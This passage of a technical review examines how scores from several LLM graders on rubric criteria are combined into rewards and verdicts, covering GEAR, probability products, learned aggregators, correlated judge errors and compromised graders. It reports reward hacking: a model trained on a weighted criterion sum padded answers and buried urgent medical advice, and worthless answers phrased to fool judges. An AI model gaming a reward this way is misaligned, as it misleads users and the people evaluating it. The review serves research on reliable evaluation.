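The example also shows why a soft discount may be better when a grader's score is uncertain. Suppose the conclusion scores 0.9 and the score for the first criterion rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A hard gate at 0.5 then raises the reward from 0.23 to 0.73, while GEAR raises it from 0.48 to 0.56 (own calculation). But the conclusion's discounted score is no longer the probability that the response drew the conclusion, since A clearly did. It is closer to an expected share of credit, and Lv and colleagues chose the shares instead of estimating them from data.

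They tested GEAR by training two models with GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The versions differed only in the rule for combining criterion scores. Qwen3-8B graded responses during training, and Qwen3-32B graded the trained models on medical conversations (HealthBench), writing tasks (WritingBench) and legal case analysis (PLawBench). Each result is the mean of three runs.

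| Model | Benchmark | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

GEAR also raised average scores by 5.5 to 6.5 points when it replaced the combining step in three existing training methods, RaR-Explicit, MeRF and RuscaRL. Its gains over the weighted sum were about as large when other graders, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini, scored the models using the benchmarks' own protocols. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the GEAR version in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

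Random links gave slightly worse results than no links at all, so the gain doesn't come simply from awarding less credit. A developer could get more than half of it just by rewording the rubric. When Lv and colleagues wrote the same conditions into the text of each criterion and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

GEAR also withholds credit that responses deserve. When the grader scored both a criterion and its condition at 0.5 or higher, GEAR kept on average only 27% of the criterion's score, and the hard gate kept 19%. A single condition with no conditions of its own would leave at least half the score (own calculation), so most of the loss must come from other conditions or from chains of them. GEAR did better on 300 human-labelled cases, keeping 65% of legitimate credit compared with 23% for the hard gate. Reviewers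 judged 91.7% of 180 sampled links valid, but nobody measured how many links the graph missed.

### Joining reward models with "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied similar reasoning to separate reward models, each trained on one property such as helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, they wanted the combined reward to reflect the probability that an output is good on every property. They had already outlined the idea in a workshop paper, *Reward Model Aggregation*.

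A reward model's raw score can't serve as a probability because only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore pick a reference response for each prompt and call an output good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they estimated a reference score that a fixed share of the model's own responses would score below. The probability that an output is good on property i is then σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ), where rᵢ is its score on that property and rᵢʳᵉᶠ is the reference's score.

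If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log P(good on all) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ).

The logarithm suits the usual training objective, which maximizes reward while penalizing departures from the original model. In the ideal case, with a penalty weight of 1, the trained model's probability of producing a response is proportional to the original model's probability times the exponential of the reward. If the reward is the log of the probability that the response is good on every criterion, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the response's original probability is weighted by its chance of being good on every criterion.

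Wang and colleagues compare two outputs, here called X and Y. The raw scores are measured from the reference.

| | Good on property 1 | Good on property 2 | Sum of raw scores | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output X | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Output Y | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums tie, while the "and" rule favours X by a factor of about 1.8. Raw scores are log-odds, which keep growing as a probability approaches 1. Raising the probability of one property from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely after training on raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation. If X's chance of being harmless dropped from 90% to 10%, raising its chance of being helpful from 90% to 99.86% would restore the raw sum, but the probability of both would still be at most 10% (own calculation).

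In experiments with a small version of PaLM 2 and reward models of 220 million parameters, the new rule beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. An output counted as a success if it scored above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The rule did better both when used in training and when used only to pick the best of up to 191 responses. The reference was essential, since the same curve with a reference fixed at zero did worse than raw scores. These models are far out of date, so the experiments show that the rule can work but give little evidence about its advantage with current graders.

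Later work used parts of the proposal. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) still compares a response with several references, but it drops the logarithm and uses the average probability of beating them. This limits how much a single very high score can raise the reward. But adding such probabilities for two properties would not act as a logical "and", because a ten-point gain on one would always offset a ten-point loss on the other (own observation). GEAR handles longer rubrics with links between criteria, but it also adds its adjusted probabilities instead of multiplying them.

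### Learning the rule from examples

A developer who doesn't trust any fixed formula can fit one to data. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), ten language-model judges, each with its own rubric for a quality such as truthfulness, harmlessness or clarity, scored 2,000 answers. A learned aggregator predicted an overall rating from the ten scores. The overall ratings came from a language model playing one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so no humans rated the answers.

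The researchers tried two kinds of aggregator, a generalized additive model (GAM) and a small neural network. The GAM fits a curve to each judge's scores and adds up the results. The neural network can also learn interactions, such as clarity counting only when an answer is true. The researchers measured success by R², the share of the variation in ratings that a method explains.

| Method | R² |
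|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear rule fitted to the data | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The linear rule accounted for more than half of the gain over the plain average. The neural network barely outperformed the GAM, so there is no evidence that interactions between qualities mattered here, though 1,600 training examples may be too few to detect them. Disagreement between personas accounted for much of what remained unexplained. When the target was the average of all 14 ratings, the GAM reached 0.695.

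Sprejer and colleagues tested robustness in two case studies. The first distorted the judges' scores, for example by making judges too harsh, too generous or reluctant to use extremes. The plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable. These distortions kept each judge's scores in the same order, so a fitted curve can largely undo them. Arbitrary answers from a judge are harder to correct, but robust averaging methods exist for that case. The second study corrupted the ratings used for training. R² stayed above 0.50 with random noise in 30% of the data, but fell below 0.40 when half of the raters avoided extreme scores. Fitting the rule therefore reduces some of the risk from distorted judges but adds a risk from errors in the training ratings.

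The harmlessness judge also had low importance in the GAM, a result that Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety-critical uses. Their measure of importance reflects statistical significance, not the size of a judge's effect, so it doesn't show exactly how little harmlessness counted. Still, if few answers in the training data are harmful, a harmlessness score predicts little about the ratings, and the fitted rule may give almost no weight to a criterion that the rubric treats as a veto. The developer would then have to impose the veto separately.

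### Whether a model can trade constraints away

The main objection to soft rules is that models learn the easiest way to earn reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a severe case in medical conversations. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a weighted sum of criteria, its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that the training didn't use fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote four times as much, and in one answer the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

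Tests on the untrained model's answers revealed the incentive in advance. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could do both and still increase its reward.

One strict approach is to give no reward when an essential criterion fails, so that extras can't compensate for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. But the results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that such strictness isn't necessary. The table shows how the score on the physicians' criteria changed when only the treatment of the rubric was different.

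| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Each criterion scored separately, then a weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with a "failure clause" for each | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 |

Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Rewarding each criterion separately caused the harm, although none of the alternatives brought the score back to the untrained model's 54.1. Halving the length limit or changing the weights made little difference.

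Multiplying probabilities removes the same incentive. If a group's reward is the product of its criteria's probabilities, improving one criterion raises the reward in proportion to the product of the others. An easy extra therefore adds almost nothing while an essential criterion is failing, and no probability has to be rounded. GEAR offers this protection only between linked criteria, because it still adds the rewards for unlinked ones. If safety is neither weighted heavily nor linked to the other criteria, an unsafe response can make up the lost reward on those criteria. A developer can prevent this by adding a hard gate for safety alone, which sets the reward to zero when the probability of safety is below a minimum.

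Some evidence also suggests that the combining rule matters less than this debate implies. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, and found that arranging the criteria in a hierarchy or changing their weights did not consistently improve evaluation. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more, which fits the large gain Lv and colleagues got from rewriting them. However, it tested evaluation rather than training, where a model could learn to exploit the rule.

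### Dependent criteria and uncalibrated scores

The product rule requires the criteria to be independent, and you can't tell from separate scores whether they are. If an output has an 80% chance of meeting each of two criteria, its chance of meeting both is 64% under independence, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. For a long rubric, the independence assumption can matter more than the scores. With twenty criteria at 95% each, independence gives 36%, but the possible range is 0% to 95% (own calculation).

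Wang and colleagues reply that they need independence only for a given prompt and response, which can hold even if helpful outputs are harmful more often than others. The assumption still fails if the same ambiguous sentence affects two judgments, or if two criteria are nearly the same.

GEAR replaces part of the independence assumption with explicit links, but it still multiplies the effects of several conditions as if they were independent. Lv and colleagues compared this shortcut with an exact calculation on the same graphs and found that rewards on HealthBench differed by only 0.004 on average. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the graph omits dependencies. GEAR also can't represent alternatives or mutually exclusive labels, so it can't handle a rubric in which exactly one label must apply. Errors shared between graders are a separate problem that requires models of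 correlated graders.

A probability is also useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs given an 80% chance of meeting a criterion do meet it. Checking this requires labeled outputs. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that scores can be far from this ideal. They took the log probability that a judge answers "Yes" to a criterion, subtracted the log probability of "No", and converted the difference to a probability with the logistic function. For one group of responses graded by Mistral-7B, 23 of the 24 results were close to 0 or 1. Probabilities this extreme provide little more information than votes, and under a product rule, one mistaken score near zero is enough to give a good output a low combined score.

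Even with equal weights, a criterion's influence also depends on the gap between a judge's average score for responses that meet it and its average for those that don't. Fan and colleagues used correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, but the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with raw scores, and from 74.6% to 71.7% with probabilities. This happened partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the noise around it. Equalizing the gaps is not the same as full calibration, but the result shows that having correct labels doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

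Their own method needs no labels. It finds a typical low and a typical high score among the responses to one prompt, then clips any score outside that range. It ranked 77.2% of the groups correctly. Mistral-7B trained with the clipped scores as its reward reached 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 48.5 when trained with probabilities, 45.8 with raw scores and 43.3 before training.

This largely answers the objection for GRPO, which only compares responses to the same prompt. It doesn't help a benchmark or a safety filter, because clipped scores are no longer probabilities that the developer can multiply or compare with a fixed passing level. Using reference responses, as Wang and colleagues do, also avoids new labels, but "good" then only means better than the reference. If the reference's score rises by one unit, an output's chance of being good can fall from 90% to 77% even though the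 output hasn't changed (own calculation). A developer who needs to know how likely an output is to meet the rubric has to label at least a sample of outputs, and label new ones as training changes what the model writes.

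## Whether real graders follow the rubric and err independently

Most of the rules described so far assume that each grader submits a consistent sheet, and the case for using a panel depends on graders making different mistakes. But language models' overall verdicts don't always follow from their own answers on the criteria, and models from different companies tend to be wrong about the same outputs.

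### Verdicts that don't follow from the criteria

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely judges' overall verdicts depend on their own criterion scores. It uses Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's response with a baseline. Four judges scored each comparison from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall score in the same reply.

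The researchers then tried to predict the overall score from the five criterion scores, using a weighted sum and a more flexible formula that also included the scores' squares and pairwise products. The table shows how much of the variation in overall scores the better of the two left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 51.9% |
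| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures don't measure how often judges broke the rubric. The instructions gave no fixed rule for the overall verdict and told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so the weights could reasonably change from query to query. The formulas also fit strict logical rules poorly. If each criterion held independently half of the time, they would leave 52% of the variation unexplained even for a judge that passed an output if and only if it met all five criteria (own calculation). Even so, when the criterion scores explain only about a tenth of the variation in the verdict, a developer can't use them as the reasons for it.

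Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges barely distinguished between the criteria. In one of their two settings, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. A grader that scores every criterion from one general impression will seldom submit the mixed sheets that cause the paradox. But voting on each criterion then corrects fewer mistakes, because a grader that is wrong on one criterion is probably wrong on the others too (own observation).

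A sharper test needs a rubric with an exact rule for the verdict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) built such a test, TradeoffBench, in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. A judge compares two responses on five yes/no criteria and may name a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on at least one criterion, the judge must answer that the rubric doesn't decide. The prompt forbids the judge to invent weights or priorities, or to choose the response that wins on more criteria. In the main test, the judges received the correct result on every criterion instead of the responses themselves, and only had to apply the rule.

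Six open-weight models with reasoning switched off made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or the 289 pairs with equal results. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, however, they named a winner in between 8.9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81.1% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. In 577 cases a judge chose the same response after the order of the two was swapped, and that response was always the one that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had ruled out a majority rule.

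Reasoning nearly eliminated violations of the rule. Three models with reasoning switched on broke it in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicting criteria. This suggests that the older Arena-Hard Auto results are a poor guide to how well current models can apply a clearly stated rule. But the judges had more trouble when they had to read real responses. On conflicts that four human raters had agreed on, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 cases despite having the explicit rule, and one open-weight judge did so in 35 of 46. Some of these judges may have applied the rule correctly but judged the individual criteria differently from the raters.

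A judge's verdict can also contradict the evidence it has just cited. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking with the labels "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The data set labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

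The panel made this kind of error on 28 of 150 claims labelled "conflicting". Xu examined the votes in the 27 cases where all three judges had given a usable answer. The judges were unanimous in 14. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to call the claim supported or refuted, so majority voting discarded a useful warning in nearly half of the errors.

A panel can avoid this by returning "conflicting" whenever any judge does. In Xu's data, this rule cut the share of conflicting claims that the panel called supported or refuted from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%, because a single mistaken judge could now change the panel's label.

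Individually, newer judges made the same error on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims, although the prompt gave three worked examples of the correct label. In a further test, the judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side on 27 conflicting claims, and on 18 of them it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 made 33 such errors and had listed opposing evidence on 23 of them. Xu did not complete a planned human check of the data set's labels, so some of these verdicts may be defensible, for instance where the opposing evidence was minor.

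### Rejecting, repairing or recomputing a sheet

Ordinary software can detect an inconsistent sheet. The developer then has to decide whether to discard it, change it to the nearest consistent sheet, or keep the criterion answers and recompute the verdict.

Pan and colleagues recommend recomputing the result by having software apply the declared rule to the criterion answers. If the rule doesn't settle the result, the developer may add an assumption but has to record it. The result always fits the rubric, but it is only as good as the criterion answers. Human ratings from the MultiPref collection show how much those answers matter. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to a person's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. These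 people mostly followed their own criterion scores but disagreed with each other about the criteria.

It is often unclear how to repair an inconsistent sheet. In the rubric with the criteria accurate, safe and acceptable, four of the eight possible sheets are inconsistent, and only (0,0,1) has a single nearest consistent sheet, (0,0,0). The sheet (1,0,1) is equally close to (1,1,1), which passes the output, and (1,0,0), which fails it (own calculation). A panel that uses the median rule doesn't need to repair sheets, because the rule can count the answers on an inconsistent sheet as they stand.

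Discarding inconsistent sheets and rerunning the grader takes more computation, but it can give the most accurate verdicts. Suppose a grader judges accuracy, safety and the overall verdict, with an independent 10% chance of getting each wrong. For an output that is both accurate and safe, the verdict computed from its accuracy and safety answers is right 81% of the time, and the grader's own verdict is right 90% of the time. Among consistent sheets, the verdict is right 97% of the time (own calculation), because a wrong verdict usually contradicts the accuracy and safety answers.

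The check would also reject about 25% of sheets for good outputs, compared with 11% for outputs that are neither accurate nor safe (own calculation). A developer who discards sheets without replacing them will therefore judge good outputs with smaller panels. The gain in accuracy disappears if the grader computes its verdict from its criterion answers, because every sheet then passes the check, even those with wrong answers. Rerunning a grader helps only if its errors can change between runs.

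### How many independent votes a panel contains

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested how often different models make the same mistakes. Nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, answered 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. One hundred people had answered each question, and the most common human answer counted as correct.

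For each pair of judges, the study calculated the correlation φ between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. If k judges have an average correlation of φ̄, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

This formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to account for people in the same group giving similar answers. On MNLI the average correlation φ̄ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would bring the number closer to 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, but never to three.

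The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random variation, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy, so the study also simulated a panel of independent judges. It estimated how often each judge confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty, drew the nine votes separately, and took the majority. The table compares the simulated panel with the real one, including on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

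| Data set | Effective votes | Accuracy if independent | Actual majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent judges. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it everywhere else. Even on the 319 MNLI questions where all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

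Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94.

Ambiguous questions can't fully explain the errors the judges seem to share. Judges who reasonably disagree with the human majority on such questions would seem to share an error, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

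The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to the panel, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that judge. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions, so the majority vote beat it by 4.5 percentage points (own calculation). A panel is a reasonable safeguard for a developer who can't tell which judge to trust, but a developer with labelled examples should first check whether one judge does better alone.

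None of these data sets uses rubrics, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern in 5,003 judgments on individual rubric criteria. The study compared language models with a different kind of grader, Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Part of the overlap may come from the human labels, since the raters were more generous than most of the judges and may have followed conventions not stated in the rubrics.

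The choice between voting on criteria and voting on verdicts also matters less when graders share errors than when they err independently. Take the earlier model with three graders, five criteria and 90% accuracy, but suppose that on each criterion all three graders copy the same answer 39% of the time, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.39. The premise-based rule now passes 75% of good outputs instead of 87%, while the conclusion-based rule passes 66% instead of 63%, so the gap between them shrinks from more than 20 percentage points to about 9. The premise-based rule wrongly passes 4.5% of outputs with one fault, up from 2.5%, and the conclusion-based rule wrongly passes 3.7%, up from 1.2% (own calculation).

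### Asking one grader several times

An easier way to get more votes is to ask one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this on RuVerBench, a collection of 2,458 pairs, each with one output and one criterion. The outputs are long research reports and records of AI agents working on software. Human annotators had decided whether each output met its criterion.

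Peng and colleagues tried repeated voting with six judges on a fifth of the data. On the research reports, taking the majority of nine answers instead of one raised every judge's score, but by less than one point. On the software tasks, five judges gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

The loss arises because adding votes makes a correct majority less likely when each vote is right less than half of the time. The same happens in a panel of independent graders. Repetition makes the judge's answers more stable, whether they are right or wrong. If a judge is right 30% of the time on a criterion, the majority is correct 22% of the time with three votes and 10% with nine (own calculation).

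GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong answer on 19.8% of the criteria for software tasks. On these criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of nine 0.0%. The last figure had to be zero because the researchers used the same nine answers to pick these criteria. Measuring the effect properly would require fresh answers. But the judge's overall score also fell, which shows that majority voting can do more harm than good.

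Many of the errors that Peng and colleagues inspected were ones that repeated grading is unlikely to correct. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or demanded something the criterion didn't require. Different models made these errors in different places. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on software tasks, which the researchers call surprisingly low.

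This result is compatible with the finding that nine judges provide two votes, although the two seem to conflict. If overlap means the number of errors both judges made divided by the number that at least one made, independent errors at these accuracies would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. The observed overlap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, which gives about two effective votes from three judges (own calculation, treating the reported balanced accuracy as plain accuracy). Calling three strong models once each may therefore work better than calling one model three times, although the study didn't test a mixed panel.

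### Estimating the errors that graders share

If graders share errors, an aggregation method can try to estimate them from the pattern of scores and correct for them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a grader's score depends on the output's true quality and also on hidden confounders, which are factors such as length or style that influence several graders at once. The method needs many outputs scored by the same graders, but no correct answers.

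CARE first calculates how strongly each pair of judges' scores still move together when the other judges' scores are held fixed. It arranges these figures in a matrix Θ and splits it into two parts,

Θ = S − L.

S is mostly zeros and captures direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. L captures the few hidden factors, including true quality, that affect many judges.

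From there the method has two versions. CARE-SVD treats the strongest pattern in L as quality and weights each judge by its part in that pattern. CARE-Tensor uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, then examines how scores from all three groups vary together. Relationships between pairs of judges aren't enough, because different sets of hidden factors can produce the same ones. With three groups, the method can estimate the typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder, such as good and long or bad and long. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular output is good.

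The weakest step is deciding which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation. If most judges responded more to length than to correctness, CARE would reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated outputs when this assumption is doubtful.

CARE was tested on 12 data sets with 11 to 20 judges, all fairly small models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The headline result is on UltraFeedback, where CARE-SVD had an error (average distance from the reference score) of 0.623, which is 26.8% lower than the 0.851 for majority voting. Plain averaging had an error of 0.686, so CARE-SVD improved on it by 9% (own calculation). Across the six data sets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD reduced error by an average of 17.4% compared with plain averaging and 12.8% compared with majority voting.

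The other six data sets use yes/no labels or choices between two responses. The table gives the accuracy of CARE-Tensor, majority voting and whichever of the six other methods without confounders did best on each data set.

| Data set | Majority vote | Best other method | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 77.9% |
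| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 64.4% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 71.8% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on every data set, by 3 to 21 points. CARE-SVD did even better on the first two data sets, but on SHP it reached only 54.3%, 8 points below majority voting. A developer would need some labelled examples to choose safely between the two versions.

CARE also resisted some answers designed to fool judges. Majority voting accepted 67.4% of worthless answers that used the phrase "Thought process:", while CARE-Tensor accepted none. For answers that used the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor lowered the rate only from 55.8% to 37.1%.

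Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) take a related approach to yes/no votes in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. An Ising model assigns a probability to every possible pattern of votes, based on each judge's tendency to vote yes and a "coupling" for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to agree. The true answers are unobserved, so the method alternates between estimating the probable answers and updating its model of the judges.

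If the couplings are the same for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights must account for judges that duplicate each other. Suppose good and bad outputs are equally common, two judges that are each right 70% of the time vote yes, and a third that is right 75% of the time votes no. If all three are independent, the output has a 64% chance of being good. If the first two always give the same answer, their votes count as one and the chance falls to 44%, which changes the verdict from good to bad (own example).

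If the couplings between judges differ for good and bad outputs, no weighted vote is enough, because how much one judge's vote should count depends on how another judge voted. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs. A polished style fools both of them on the same bad outputs, but their mistakes on good outputs are independent. Two yes votes favour "good" by only 3.2 to 1, while two no votes favour "bad" by 20 to 1. If the judges were fully independent, both ratios would be 16 to 1 (own example).

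Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a method assuming judges err independently can choose the less likely answer, even if it uses each judge's exact accuracy. They also prove that adding judges doesn't remove this disadvantage when hidden factors influence the judges. They report better results than the classical methods on three real data sets, though their abstract doesn't say how large the improvement is.

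### Whether better aggregation can recover the lost votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It tried three alternatives to majority voting. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct answers, assuming that judges err independently given the true answer. The second weights judges by their measured accuracy, and the third chooses weights that reduce correlated errors.

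The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Dawid–Skene raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting by correlation closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. The study concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel, and argues that the same limit would apply to CARE, which it didn't test.

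That conclusion goes further than the experiments. Correlated errors can help if the shared influence affects some judges more than others. Suppose one judge's score is the output's quality plus a bonus for length, and another's is only that bonus. The second judge is useless alone, but subtracting its score from the first judge's leaves exactly the quality. If all the judges instead add the same bonus to the quality, no combination of their scores can separate quality from length (own example). The effective number of votes can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the average correlation.

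Both sets of results suggest that methods that assume independence are unreliable. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Dawid–Skene did 10.5 points better than majority voting on one data set and 15 points worse on two others, so it was as unreliable there as in the study of nine judges. The results differ only on methods that model shared errors, and they don't directly conflict there because the study of nine judges tried just one simple method of that kind.

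The two studies also measure success differently: one reports how much of the gap to an ideal panel was closed, and the other reports the reduction in actual error. Measured as a reduction in error, Dawid–Skene's gain on AlphaNLI is 7%, and CARE-Tensor's gain over majority voting on PKU-BETTER is 26% (own calculation). The difference therefore remains on a common measure, but it could come from the judges as much as from the methods. The small models used to test CARE may have more varied biases for it to separate, and they returned numerical scores, which contain more information than the single labels in the other study. Nobody has yet shown that CARE works as well on a panel of strong, similar models.

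Zhao and colleagues also leave the best single judge out of their main comparisons. In the other study, the best single judge beat the whole panel on three of the four data sets. A developer who has labelled outputs can find out which approach works best for a particular panel by comparing the best judge, a majority vote and a method such as CARE on outputs not used to choose between them. Measuring dependence, at least, doesn't need a huge sample, since the estimated number of effective votes stabilised after about 200 questions. The results may not carry over to a grader that someone has deliberately corrupted, because its future errors need not follow the pattern of its past ones.

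Neither CARE nor the Ising model includes the rubric's constraints. A developer who applies either method separately to accuracy, safety and the verdict may therefore estimate that an output is accurate and safe but not acceptable. The developer can avoid this by applying the method only to the basic criteria and then deriving the verdict, or by applying it only to the graders' verdicts, but still has to choose between the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. Deriving the verdict by multiplying probabilities also requires the criteria to be independent, and correcting for errors shared between graders doesn't guarantee that (own observation).

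## What one compromised grader can change and how it is tested

Methods that learn from past grades offer little protection if a grader starts behaving differently. A developer can instead ask how much the result would change if one grader were compromised, meaning that its answers could be arbitrary because of a fault, a bias or an adversary.

### Faults, biases and adversaries

Random faults are common enough to measure. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) counted how often their software couldn't extract a score from a judge's reply. The software records such a reply as zero on every criterion. Across 13 open-weight judges, the average failure rate was 0.6% on one data set and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33%.

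A steady bias pushes a grader's answers in one direction. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges assessed the same 3,241 computer programs, of which 80.4% were correct. The most lenient judge rejected 10.5% and the strictest 52.6%. The worst case is an adversary that knows the other graders' answers, because it can choose its own separately for each output.

The table uses the earlier model, but with one of the three graders compromised. An output must meet five criteria, and the two working graders each judge each criterion correctly 90% of the time (own calculation).

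| Third grader | Good output passes, premise-based | Good output passes, conclusion-based | Output with one fault passes, premise-based | Output with one fault passes, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 86.8% | 63.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Answers every criterion at random | 59.0% | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Always answers no | 34.9% | 34.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
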